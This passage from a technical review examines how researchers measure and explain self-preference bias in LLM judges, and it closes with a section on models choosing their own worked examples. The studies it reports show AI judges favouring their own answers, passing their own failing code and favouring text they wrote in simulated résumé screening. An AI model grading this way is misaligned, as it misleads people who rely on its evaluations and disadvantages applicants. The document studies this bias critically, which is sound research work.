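Ansari and colleagues used the same idea when they compared each model's ranking of its own medical answers with the other models' rankings. Mikhailov and colleagues combine control judges with human labels:

net preference = (judge's rate − human rate) − (control judges' rate − human rate)

If every judge gives a usable verdict on every pair, the human rate cancels, leaving the judge's rate minus the control judges' rate. The human labels then don't affect the result, though they show whether the judge or the controls are further from the human rate. In practice, some judges returned unusable verdicts, so the cancellation may not be exact. An experimenter who wants only the net figure could probably skip the human labels and collect the control judges' verdicts instead.

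Mikhailov and colleagues report this figure for twelve combinations of judge and author, using six control judges from other families. Nine were positive, by 5.2 to 11.0 points. But only two of the twelve test a model on its own answers, while the other ten test it on answers from related models. When judging their own answers, GPT-4o-mini favoured itself by 10.0 points and Llama-3.3-70B marked itself down by 3.2.

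A preference for longer answers could explain some of these results. The table shows six of them with two other measurements from the same benchmark: how much more often the judge picked the longer answer than people did, and how long the author's answers were compared with those of the other four models. GPT-4 and the two older Llama and Claude models wrote the English answers, while the newer models wrote those in the other six languages.

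| Judge | Author | Net preference (points) | Judge's extra taste for length (points) | Author's average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | +10.0 | +10.8 | Longest in all six languages |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 | −7.0 | +14.5 | Shortest |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4 | +11.0 | −4.4 | Shortest |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3-70B | +5.3 | +10.8 | Longest |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.3-70B | −3.2 | +9.8 | Second to fourth |
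| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3 Opus | +6.3 | +9.4 | Second shortest |

GPT-4o-mini favoured long answers, including its own, and disfavoured GPT-4's short ones. GPT-5 picked longer English answers less often than people did, and it favoured GPT-4's answers. Length could explain both patterns even if authorship had no effect on the judge's choices. Claude Sonnet 4 is harder to explain this way, since it favoured long answers in general but also the rather short ones of an older Claude model. A better test would compare only answers of similar length, or add length to a regression.

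Control judges also need to be competent. Among the six controls, Phi-4-mini returned usable verdicts only 63% of the time in the main test, and Qwen2.5-7B often picked whichever answer came first. A control that is close to guessing gives every author about half the wins, so a competent judge will seem to favour a model's answers too much when those answers are simply good.

### Pairs of equal quality

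Instead of estimating δ, an experimenter can look only at pairs where it should be close to zero. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, did this with 20 models and 100 AlpacaEval requests:

1. All 20 models answer every request, giving 2,000 answers.
2. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are not among the 20, score each answer from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer's quality is the average of all these scores.
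3. Two answers to the same request count as equal if their scores differ by at most 0.25.
4. Each model compares its own answers with other models' equal answers, in both orders. It gets a vote for itself only if it picks its own answer both times.
5. The model also compares pairs of equal answers by other models. One answer in each pair is the designated target, and the baseline is how often the model picks the target in both orders.

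Self-preference is the rate in step 4 minus the baseline in step 5. In one equal pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2-Thinking both suggest cleaning a showerhead by tying a bag of vinegar around it, and differ mainly in their optional tips.

Scoring the answers cost $77.81, which doesn't include the cost of the comparisons. Those involved about 25,000 pairs containing a judge's own answer, each shown twice. Yang and colleagues estimate that using three human raters per answer would have cost $5,000 to $7,500.

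Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were near zero. The table shows a selection, with the share of 100 easy pairs, whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points, that each judge got right:

| Judge | Picks own answer | Baseline | Difference | Easy pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 | 82% |
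| Gemma-3-27B | 0.568 | 0.416 | +0.152 | 81% |
| Grok-4-Fast | 0.373 | 0.337 | +0.035 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | +0.024 | 82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.008 | 0.105 | −0.097 | 55% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.119 | 0.271 | −0.151 | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 | 84% |

LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in both orders in 74.1% of supposedly equal pairs, compared with 19.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These extremes changed little with the definition of "equal". With thresholds from 0 to 0.75, LongCat's difference stayed between 0.266 and 0.336 and Claude's between −0.228 and −0.196. Yang and colleagues also break down the results by task type, but their two breakdowns conflict. Gemma-3-27B's figure for writing tasks is −0.12 in one and +0.117 in the other, so only the overall results are usable.

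Seven of the 20 judges got fewer than 80% of the easy pairs right, the minimum that Yang and colleagues set for taking a result seriously. Of the 13 that passed, six favoured themselves, five favoured others and two showed almost no preference either way. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking performed at about chance, which is surprising for strong reasoning models. They had to answer with a single letter and no explanation, which may have hurt their performance.

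Subtracting the baseline does not cancel general preferences, such as for longer answers or a particular style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. They draw the baseline from ordered pairs of other models' answers, and either answer in a pair is equally likely to be the target. An answer that the judge prefers in both orders is therefore the target half the time. This makes the baseline about half the rate at which the judge picks the same answer in both orders, whatever its reasons.

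A judge that always picks the longer answer and has no other preferences gives the same verdicts in either order, so its baseline is 0.5. If its own answer is the longer one in 80% of equal pairs, its difference is 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.30, almost the same as LongCat's. If its own answer is longer in only 27% of them, the difference is −0.23, like Claude's. The method corrects for judges whose verdicts depend on position, but averaging over other models' styles can't remove a judge's liking or dislike of the style it happens to write in.

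The baseline also limits how negative a result can be. The rate in step 4 can't fall below zero, so the lowest possible difference for DeepSeek-R1 is −0.105, close to its actual result of −0.097. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have reached −0.422. Comparing the two models' results directly would greatly understate DeepSeek-R1's bias against its own answers.

The answers in a pair may not be equal either. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on the average answer, more than twice the threshold. Random scoring errors would mostly add noise, but if both scorers undervalued what a particular model does well, that model would be right to prefer its own answer in many "equal" pairs. Yang and colleagues did check a deliberately difficult sample against groupings by three experts, which matched the scores on whether two answers were equal 79.8% of the time.

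Having control judges compare the same pairs would clearly improve this test. If other capable judges also picked LongCat's answer about 74% of the time, the answer was probably better or in a style that models generally like. If they picked it about half the time, the preference would be specific to LongCat, though it could still be a preference for a style. The negative result for Llama-3.3-70B already has some support from control judges, since the PRIMEAPE comparison used them and also found that the model slightly disfavoured its own answers.

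### Yes-or-no criteria

In rubric-based judging, the judge gets a narrower question and doesn't see a rival answer. On IFEval, where a script can check the criteria, Pombal and colleagues found much less self-preference with this format than with pairwise comparison, but no clear improvement over asking for a single overall score.

Their test without an answer key used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with 48,562 criteria written for them, such as whether an answer tells the user to seek emergency care. They used a majority vote of five models as the reference. The self-preference ratio, which they had also calculated for programming problems, was clearly above 1 for six of the twelve judges, clearly below 1 for four, and close to 1 for GPT-oss-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.54, and Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest, 0.71.

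GPT-5's result held up in a stricter comparison. Pombal and colleagues looked only at criteria that, according to the panel, both GPT-5's answer and Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer failed. GPT-5 still marked its own answers as passing 1.46 times as often as Claude's. This comparison keeps the question and the criterion fixed, much as a proxy answer does, but one answer's failure may still be more obvious than the other's.

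To show what this does to a benchmark, they also calculated each judge's effect on the final scores, which run from 0 to 100:

deviation = (judge's score − panel's score) − the judge's average difference from the panel

The second subtraction corrects for a judge that is lenient with everyone. Gemma-3-4B overscored itself by 10.9 points and GPT-5 by 4.6, which could change the order of leading models. The ratio ranks these two differently because a lenient judge can pass many of its own failures without having a high ratio. Gemma-3-4B's ratio was only 1.16.

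The evidence that judges favour themselves in these scores is weaker than the clear pattern Pombal and colleagues describe. Seven of the twelve deviations were positive and five negative, and all were smaller than 3 points except those of GPT-5 and Gemma-3-4B. GPT-5's figure also depends on which judges it is compared with. The ten judges from other developers placed it an average of 4.8 points below the panel's score, so GPT-5 rated itself more than 9 points higher than they did. Much of this gap comes from small models that marked down GPT-5, the strongest contestant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it 1.9 points more than the panel did, only 2.8 points less than GPT-5 gave itself.

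Self-preference also varied with the criteria. Judges were more inclined to excuse their own answers on criteria that describe a fault, such as "is overly verbose", and on those about communication or emergency referrals. They were less inclined to on criteria about following instructions, which leave less to opinion.

### When the other writer is a person

In all these experiments, every answer came from a model. When a model screens job applications or recommends products, it may be comparing its own text with a person's. If it prefers its own, it may favour itself, or it may favour any AI-written text, whichever model wrote it.

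*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested both comparisons. Each model chose between its own version of a résumé text and one written by a person or another model. The models tended to prefer their own text in both cases, and the bias against human writing was especially large. In a simulation of hiring in 24 occupations, applicants whose résumés were written by the screening model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. These are relative increases, so if 10% of the human-written résumés made the shortlist, between 12.3% and 16% of the others would.

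Only the comparison with other models' résumés tests whether a model favours its own writing. The shortlisting figures compare model-written résumés with human-written ones, so they combine that preference with any preference for model-written text in general. An applicant who used a different model from the employer's might have gained much of the same advantage.

*AI–AI Bias* (Laurito et al., 2025) tested whether models prefer AI-written text in general over human-written text. Models chose between two consumer products, academic papers or films, one described by a person and the other by a model. They chose the option with the AI-written description more often than human participants did. The human choices help to correct for quality, since a model may write a better description. Because the study didn't test whether models prefer their own text to other models' text, the result shouldn't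 count as evidence that a model favours itself.

Separating the two effects requires three versions of the same résumé or advertisement, written by the judge, another model and a person. If the judge picked its own version over the human one 80% of the time, and the other model's version over the human one 75% of the time, most of the human writer's disadvantage would not be due to the judge favoring its own writing.

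## Finding the cause: recognition, familiarity or labels

Researchers have proposed four explanations for why a judge favours its own answers:

- **Recognition.** The judge detects that it wrote the answer, and favours it for that reason.
- **Familiarity.** The judge favours text with low perplexity, and its own text usually has low perplexity. It doesn't need to detect who wrote anything.
- **Agreement.** The judge favours the answer that says what it would have said, as a person marking their own test would tend to do.
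- **Labels.** The prompt says or implies that the judge wrote the answer, and the judge favours it whatever the text is like.

An experimenter can test these by changing one thing about the answers and watching what happens to the preference:

| Explanation | Another model rewords the judge's answer | Both answers have the same perplexity | The prompt names the wrong author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Preference falls | Preference remains | Preference follows the label, if the judge believes it |
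| Familiarity | Preference falls | Preference disappears | No change |
| Agreement | Little change | Preference mostly remains | No change |
| Labels | No change | No change | Preference follows the label |

Rewording alone can't separate recognition from familiarity, because it makes a text both harder to recognise and less familiar. Comparing answers with similar perplexity can separate them, but only if the judge doesn't use perplexity to tell who wrote a text.

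### The case for recognition

Panickssery and colleagues argued for recognition as the cause in 2024, using models that are now several generations old. They took 1,000 news articles each from XSUM, which has one-sentence human summaries, and CNN/DailyMail, where the human summaries are a few short highlights. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model then summarised the same articles in the same formats.

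Each model received its own summary paired with one by a person or another model. In separate conversations, it had to pick the better summary and the one it had written, replying "1" or "2". Its score on each question was the probability it gave to its own summary, averaged over both orders of the pair.

Given two summaries, GPT-4 identified its own 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Llama 2 could only tell its summaries from human ones, and GPT-3.5 had trouble telling its own from GPT-4's. The task was harder when the models saw a single summary and had to answer whether they had written it. Only GPT-4 could then distinguish its own summaries from the others, and even it usually answered that it had not written them.

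Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using 500 of the articles. Both models reached over 90% accuracy, and training on one dataset also improved recognition on the other. Across the trained and untrained models, self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition.

A correlation like this could have other causes, and the researchers tested two. First, the training might have made the models write better summaries, which they then recognised by their quality. But judges slightly preferred the summaries written before training, giving the newer ones an average score of 0.46. Second, any fine-tuning might raise both scores, so the researchers also trained the models on unrelated tasks: picking the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, always answering "1", and answering at random. These models fell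 on the same line as the others.

These control models are hard to interpret. If a model trained to count vowels stays on the line, its recognition and preference scores either changed together or both stayed the same, even though it was never trained to recognise anything. A factor that affects both scores would also produce this pattern. One candidate is confidence, since training on recognition made the models' answers more extreme in general.

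The format of the questions is another possible explanation. Both questions began with the same instruction and asked for only a "1" or "2". A model trained on hundreds of examples to reply with the number of its own summary may keep doing so when asked which summary is better. GPT-3.5's results fit this explanation. After it was trained on XSUM, the rank correlation between its two answers about the same pair rose from 0.41 to 0.74 on XSUM and from 0.37 to 0.82 on CNN/DailyMail. Llama 2's results don't fit, because its correlation on XSUM fell from 0.73 to 0.58.

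Panickssery and colleagues also labelled each summary with its source, sometimes falsely. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the other summary when the labels were swapped. Swapping the labels had no clear effect on CNN/DailyMail or for Llama 2. This is evidence that a label can change a verdict, but it doesn't show that a judge works out who wrote an unlabelled summary.

They describe their results as evidence for a causal link but say the experiments can't fully establish one. They also didn't measure which summaries were better, so their evidence of bias is indirect. When two models compared their summaries, the probabilities that each picked its own added up to more than 1. For example, if GPT-4 picks its own summary over GPT-3.5's with probability 0.7, and GPT-3.5 picks its own over GPT-4's with probability 0.5, the two models can't both be right about the same pairs.

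Roytburg and colleagues later reran the summary comparisons with GPT-5 supplying the reference labels, and the proxy control removed the apparent bias. GPT-4 picked its own inferior summaries 49.2% of the time on CNN/DailyMail and 47.2% on XSUM, but it picked other models' inferior summaries even more often, by 17.8 and 22.8 percentage points. GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern. Each result rests on only 59 to 173 cases, and GPT-5's labels may be biased towards certain kinds of summary. Still, if these judges don't favour their own bad summaries, there is no self-preference on this task for recognition to explain.

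### Changing the words

Panickssery and colleagues suggested a more direct test: reword a model's text so that the model can't recognise it, and see whether the preference goes away. Mahbub and Feng did this using QuALITY, where each question has a known answer and the models also write a short explanation of their choice. In pairs where the judge had answered incorrectly and the other model correctly, judges tended to prefer the answers they identified as their own, with a correlation of 0.63.

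An outside model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. After the edits, judges were slightly worse at recognising their own answers and picked their own wrong answers less often. The edits had much less effect when the same judges compared answers by two other models. Human raters saw no difference in quality between the original and edited versions of 500 answers. The change in preference therefore seems to depend on the judge having written the text.

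This supports the recognition and familiarity explanations equally. Mahbub and Feng chose the method because small edits raise a text's perplexity most for the model that wrote it, an effect that some detectors of AI-written text rely on. A judge that simply preferred low-perplexity text, without recognizing its own writing, would react the same way.

Some of their figures also fit poorly with the idea that lower recognition caused the improvement. Mistral-Small-24B improved the most of four additional judges, from picking the correct answer in 26.8% of these pairs to 33.5%. But it already rarely identified its own answers, and its recognition accuracy fell only from 8.3% to 7.1%. OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B improved less, from 28.3% to 31.4%, although its recognition accuracy fell more, from 76.2% to 72.9%. The comparison is rough because the recognition figures cover all pairs and the others cover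 only pairs that the judge lost.

Next, Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. Judges then picked their own wrong answers more often than before, although the preference should have shrunk if it depended on style. They also became better at identifying which answer was originally theirs. Mahbub and Feng conclude that without the difference in style, judges chose the answer they agreed with.

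This result also casts doubt on how researchers measure recognition. A judge that sees two answers in the same style and has to say which one it wrote could sensibly pick the one it thinks is correct. It would then give the same reply to "which is yours?" and "which is better?" only because it agrees with that answer. This could produce the correlation of 0.63 even if judges never recognised their own style.

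In a final experiment, Mahbub and Feng tested style against agreement by showing each judge its own chosen option with an explanation by the other model, and the other model's option with an explanation by the judge. The three stronger judges moved towards the option they had rejected, which now came with their own explanation. The two weaker judges moved towards the other model's explanation. Mahbub and Feng take this as a sign that strong models recognise and favour their own writing. But strong models probably write more convincing explanations than weak ones, and a judge that preferred the better explanation, whoever wrote it, would behave the same way.

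### The case for familiarity

Wataoka and colleagues proposed that judges prefer their own answers because they prefer familiar text. They used Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people compared answers by two models. They measured bias as how often a judge agrees with people who preferred its own answer, minus how often it agrees with people who preferred the other answer. GPT-4 had the highest bias of eight models. It agreed with people in 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs where they preferred its answer, but in only 118 of the 278 pairs where they preferred the other answer, so its bias was 0.945 − 0.425 = 0.520.

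To look for the cause, they calculated each judge's perplexity on both answers in each pair and grouped the pairs by the difference. In each group, they compared how often the judge picked an answer with how often people did. They could do this for six open models, all from 2023. Most favoured answers with lower perplexity, and four, including two versions of Vicuna, did so more strongly than people. Later tests with Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also found a stronger preference for these answers than in people.

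They then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from the pairs that didn't. For four of the six judges, the results at a given difference in perplexity were similar in both sets. This is what the familiarity explanation predicts, and it is hard to reconcile with recognition as a separate cause.

However, four old models are a narrow basis for a general conclusion. The analysis leaves out GPT-4, the judge with by far the largest bias, because OpenAI didn't provide the probabilities needed to calculate its perplexity. The Llama models had written none of the answers, so their preference for familiar text can't show that familiarity explains self-preference.

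Wataoka and colleagues also measured perplexity without changing it, so another property that goes with low perplexity could explain the judge's choices. Lehr and colleagues raise the possibility that a model writes in a certain style because it judges that style to be good, as a person might imitate an admired author. The judge's preference for the style would then give its own text low perplexity, and perplexity would predict its choices without causing them. Training could easily produce such a preference, since developers train a model to write the kind of answers that raters reward, and the same training may shape how it grades.

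Wataoka and colleagues found that many of GPT-4's biased verdicts involved its habits in answering, not factual errors. Its reminder, in the answer about blue items, that a language model can't see the user's surroundings seems to be an example of such a habit. The researchers suggest that an advanced model may use its own policies to decide between answers of similar quality.

### Testing recognition and familiarity together

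Pombal and colleagues tested both explanations on newer models, using the ratio described earlier, where 1 means no self-preference. Both tests covered the nine judges in their study with openly available weights, because calculating perplexity requires access to the weights.

For familiarity, they sorted all the outputs that a judge had seen into four groups by perplexity, and recalculated the ratio within each group. Only the group with the lowest perplexity is informative, because few of a judge's own outputs fall in the others. For recognition, they asked each judge whether it had written each output, and split the judge's own outputs by its reply. The table gives the ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

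| Benchmark | Lowest perplexity | Judge says it wrote the output | Judge says it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programs) | 1.48 (1.10–2.61) | 1.88 (1.75–2.02) | 0.72 (0.67–0.78) |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 1.03 (1.01–1.06) | 1.01 (0.99–1.03) | 0.78 (0.67–0.94) |
| IFEval (simple instructions) | 0.94 (0.89–1.03) | 1.16 (1.06–1.29) | 1.09 (0.99–1.21) |

The result for programs counts against familiarity as the full explanation. Even among programs with low perplexity, judges passed their own failing programs 1.48 times as often as other models'. But the low-perplexity group covers a quarter of all outputs, and a judge's own programs probably have the lowest perplexity within it, so some difference in familiarity remains. On the other two benchmarks, judges showed little self-preference in this group. That is weak evidence for familiarity, because these nine judges showed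 little self-preference on those benchmarks overall, with average ratios of about 1.0 on HealthBench and 1.1 on IFEval.

One judge, GPT-oss-120B, may also account for much of the result on programs. Its overall ratio was 5.97, and without it the average ratio of the nine judges falls from about 1.8 to about 1.3. GPT-5 had the highest ratio but wasn't among the nine, so the most biased judge is again missing from the perplexity test.

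The split by recognition looks stronger. Judges were lenient towards failing programs they said they had written. They were stricter with programs they had written but disowned than with other models' programs. On HealthBench, the gap comes entirely from strictness towards disowned answers, and on IFEval there is hardly any gap.

Pombal and colleagues conclude that self-preference is more closely associated with recognition than with perplexity. But as with Mahbub and Feng's correlation, the causation could be reversed. A judge that thinks a program is correct may be more willing to claim that it wrote the program, and will also be more likely to pass it. This would produce a high ratio for programs the judge claims and a low ratio for programs it disowns, even if it couldn't recognize its own work.

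Splitting the other models' programs in the same way would help separate the effect of real authorship from that of the judge's belief about authorship. Suppose a judge passes 30% of the failing programs it correctly identifies as its own, and also 30% of the other models' failing programs that it mistakes for its own. Real authorship would then make no difference, and only the judge's belief about authorship, or the impression of quality behind that belief, would matter. If it passed only 15% of the failing programs it mistook for its own, something about its own work would also be affecting its verdicts, beyond that belief.

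Output length was associated with self-preference at least as strongly as recognition was. On LiveCodeBench, across all twelve judges, the ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own programs and 5.32 for the longest quarter. Pombal and colleagues suggest that long outputs are harder to evaluate. A judge that can't easily find the fault in a long program may instead judge it by whether it would have taken the same approach, which would be a case of agreement.

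### Labels on text the model didn't write

Chae and colleagues removed the judge's writing altogether. Their ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose 30 sets of story elements from the shared pool. A simple classifier that compared each set with the others identified the right model for 50.7% of the sets, against 10% by chance.

The ten models then scored all 300 sets without labels, three times each. Seven of them gave their own sets higher average scores than other models' sets. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points on the seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's sets among the best. Chae and colleagues therefore used a regression to account for how strict each judge was and how good each model's sets were. With all ten judges included, the estimated self-preference was 0.181 points, about the same as the average of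 the ten raw gaps.

They then excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave almost every set one of two adjacent scores, and the average fell to 0.003. These two judges had almost no raw preference for their own sets, but they had raised the average, probably because a judge that scores everything alike will overrate its own sets if other judges consider them weak. This appears as self-preference in the regression, although the judge treats every model's sets the same.

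When Chae and colleagues kept all ten judges and let the size of the effect differ between them, the average was again not significant, but the effects had a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points, depending on the criterion. Some judges therefore probably scored their own choices higher than the regression predicted, and others lower.

The labelled test paired one of a judge's own sets with a set by another model that the judge had scored almost equally. Each set appeared under both labels, and the self-label raised the average score by 0.43 points. The effect was largest for how well the elements depended on one another (0.57) and for originality (0.53), and smallest for coherence (0.29). The true source had no measurable effect, largely because the pairs were chosen to have nearly equal scores.

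Comparing these scores with the unlabelled ones shows the effect of each label, which the gap between the two labelled scores doesn't show. Six of the ten judges raised their scores when a set was labelled as their own and lowered them when the label named another model. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores by 0.28 points for sets labelled as its own but did not lower them for the others. GPT-5.5 lowered its scores by 0.34 points when the label named another model but did not change them for sets labelled as its own.

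Chae and colleagues repeated the labelled test on the models' research proposals, after another model had rewritten them all in a common style. On a ten-point scale, the self-label raised overall scores by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. The label's effect therefore depends on what the judge is rating.

Chae and colleagues argue that their results count against familiarity as the cause of self-preference. Familiarity can't explain why a label changes the score of an identical set. That is true, but it only shows that labels have an effect of their own. They also point out that each model's own choices should have been the most familiar to it, yet the judges didn't favour them on average. This argument is weaker if familiarity means the probability of the words in a text, which is what Wataoka and colleagues were writing about. All the models chose from the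 same sentences, so a preference for familiar wording should have disappeared, as it did on average.

The unlabelled result fits the recognition explanation equally well. A classifier could identify the source of a set by comparing it with many others, but a judge reading one set at a time may have had too little information to do so. The result fits the agreement explanation less well, since a judge might be expected to like the elements it had chosen. However, the models chose elements that would be useful for a story and then scored the sets on other qualities, such as originality. Agreement may also matter more for questions with a right answer, where a judge that makes the same mistake twice will see its earlier answer as correct.

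### Names and makers

Lehr and colleagues changed which model the judge was told it was, using the one-line identity instruction described earlier. They ran 72 experiments on eight models, with about 41,000 queries, mostly using the task of matching names to pleasant and unpleasant words.

GPT-4o also favoured the company behind its assigned identity. Its answers favoured OpenAI over Google 98% of the time when the line identified it as ChatGPT, but only 10% of the time when the line identified it as Gemini. The same happened with an invented model called Kingo and its invented maker, which the models could not have learned about in training.

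But existing associations still mattered. Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, over OpenAI's Sam Altman about 95% of the time, whether it was told it was Gemini or ChatGPT. Even when told it was ChatGPT, it slightly favoured the name Gemini over GPT, choosing it 56% of the time.

The identity line might work just by mentioning a name. To test this, the experimenters wrote "You are not ChatGPT" instead. The preference for GPT did not appear, and the models often favoured the other name more strongly. A model might also be playing a character that speaks well of itself. Adding an instruction to be neutral and unbiased hardly changed the results, which Lehr and colleagues take as evidence against role-play. This evidence is weaker, because a model that is role-playing can also fail to follow the instruction.

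Lehr and colleagues also replaced the names with pronouns and gave the models no identity. The two models they tested paired pleasant words with "me" and unpleasant words with "them". They conclude that the models associate themselves with good things, and that an identity line directs this association towards a particular name. The models could have picked up the association from human writing, in which people often speak well of themselves, so it needn't involve any sense of self.

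Three further experiments are closer to grading. Models rated job applicants who had praised one AI model and dismissed another, security software built on different models, and medical chatbots. The ratings favoured the option that matched the assigned identity in 20 of 24 comparisons. GPT-4o gave a GPT-powered medical chatbot 4.77 out of 7 for safety and a Gemini-powered one 4.61 when the line identified it as ChatGPT. When the line identified it as Gemini, the scores were 4.57 and 5.12. Most of the differences were under a quarter of a point, though that could decide a close choice.

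The prompts in these tests used names or pronouns such as "me", and none asked a model to judge its own anonymous answers. The results therefore can't explain why a judge favours unlabelled text that it wrote. Most experiments on judges also query the models through a programming interface, where GPT-4o showed no preference for its own name until the experimenters gave it an identity. The effect is more relevant when someone asks a finished product to compare named AI systems, because the product's opening instructions usually include the model's name.

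### Which explanations can hold together

Labels can affect scores whatever causes self-preference in unlabelled text, because they add information that the text doesn't contain. A developer could therefore remove every label and still have a biased judge. Ansari and colleagues found self-preference when answers were anonymous, and slightly less when the models' names were shown. A conversation can also imply authorship without a label, as in self-attribution bias.

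When text is unlabelled, the way judges treat related models can help show whether recognition causes self-preference. If a judge favours an answer because it recognises it as its own, it should favour related models' answers less, unless it mistakes them for its own. Ansari and colleagues found that judges favoured answers from their own family about as much as their own answers. On LiveCodeBench, Pombal and colleagues found a ratio of 1.78 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged its own failing programs and 1.62 when it judged those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-oss-120B was more lenient towards GPT-5's failing programs (8.95) than towards its own (5.97), although GPT-5's mistakes may be harder to spot.

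Familiarity and agreement both predict this pattern. Models from one developer often learn from similar data and feedback, so they are likely to write in similar ways and make similar mistakes. Both explanations could be true. Familiar wording could decide between two well-written essays, and a shared misconception could lead a judge to accept a wrong answer in mathematics. Mahbub and Feng's experiments suggest that both can affect the same comparison, since changing two words weakened the preference but putting both answers in the judge's words didn't remove it.

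Recognition could still play a part alongside familiarity. A judge might recognize its own text by its low perplexity, that is, by how predictable the text is to it. But the evidence doesn't yet show that recognition changes the verdict. A judge that favors predictable text and views that match its own would pass most of the tests that researchers have used as evidence of recognition, even if it didn't recognize its own text.

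A more decisive experiment would use ordinary answers of equal quality and vary perplexity and stated authorship separately. Each judge would grade its own answers and other models' answers that have the same perplexity and reach the same conclusion. Each answer would be shown labelled as the judge's own, labelled as another model's, and unlabelled. If the judge still favoured its own unlabelled answers, recognition would be a much more plausible cause. If it favoured only the answers labelled as its own, familiarity, agreement and labels would be enough to explain the results so far.

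## Choosing demonstrations: a model's own examples or someone else's

A model can help prepare its own demonstrations, or worked examples, at three steps:

- writing the examples, whether the questions, the solutions or both
- filtering a pool of examples to keep the useful ones
- picking which examples to show for a given question

If a model's own examples raise its score, they are useful, but that alone isn't evidence of bias. To show bias, the model would have to choose its own examples when someone else's would have helped it more.

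### Writing examples

An early method comes from Kim, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Generated In-Context Learning*. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, for tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. The method handles each test review separately:

1. Generate. The prompt contains the test review and asks for a new review with a stated label, such as "negative". The model writes eight examples that cover all the labels.
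2. Label. Each new review takes the label that the prompt asked for, and nobody checks it.
3. Answer. The eight examples go into a prompt before the test review, and the model chooses the label to which it gives the highest probability.

On two sets of film reviews, eight generated examples beat up to five real ones drawn at random from the training data, so one generated example was worth about 0.6 of a real one. The generated examples also had an advantage, because the model's prompt for writing them included the test review. They helped less when the prompt left it out.

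*Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners* (2023) applied the idea to reasoning by having the model recall and solve three related problems before solving the one it was given. *Are Human-Generated Demonstrations Necessary for In-Context Learning?* (Li, Wang and Li, 2023) compared a similar method, self-contemplation prompting, with using the same number of human-made examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent when the models reasoned step by step. MATH consists of competition problems, and GSM8K of school-level word problems.

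| Model and benchmark | No examples | Human-made examples | Own examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MATH | 31.7 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 73.4 | 77.4 | 77.0 |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU | 60.5 | 69.6 | 71.4 |
| GPT-4, MATH | 32.6 | 42.3 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 86.7 | 92.0 | 92.1 |
| GPT-4, MMLU | 82.2 | 86.0 | 86.5 |

The model's own examples did about as well as the human-made ones, but the model had the advantage of writing new examples for every question, while the human-made examples stayed the same throughout a benchmark. Li and colleagues credit this tailoring for the better results on MATH.

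In *Auto-ICL* (Yang, Ma and Wei, 2023), however, models did slightly worse on average with their own examples (63.0%) than with no examples and an instruction to think step by step (63.9%). Their own examples raised accuracy on arithmetic from 63.9% to 75.3% but lowered it on the other three kinds of task.

### Filtering a pool

If the training questions have known answers, a developer can discard solutions that reach the wrong one. Agarwal and colleagues (2024) did this for many-shot prompting, in which a prompt holds far more examples than the usual handful. The model writes a solution to each training question, and only solutions with the correct final answer go into the prompt. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Few to Many*, extended this into an algorithm called BRIDGE:

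1. The model answers every training question without examples.
2. A script keeps the solutions whose final answers are correct.
3. The algorithm puts different subsets of these solutions into the prompt and measures the model's accuracy on validation questions.
4. A statistical model uses these scores to predict which untested subset might do better. The algorithm tests that subset, updates the prediction and repeats until it has used up its budget.
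5. The best subset becomes the demonstrations for a new attempt at all the training questions, which produces a new pool, and the cycle starts again.

The usefulness of the examples varied widely. In one task about geometric shapes, about ten of the highest-ranked examples worked at least as well as the thirty lowest-ranked. When Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro solved the training questions again, using its five best examples as a guide, the new solutions also worked better than the old ones. Authorship can't explain either difference, because Gemini wrote the reasoning in all the examples.

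A model can also filter examples that it didn't write. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose a method for this, called FEEDER, in *Large Language Models are Demonstration Pre-Selectors for Themselves*. It is based on whether one example is sufficient or necessary for another. An example is sufficient if adding it to the prompt corrects the model's wrong answer to the other, and necessary if removing it makes a right answer wrong.

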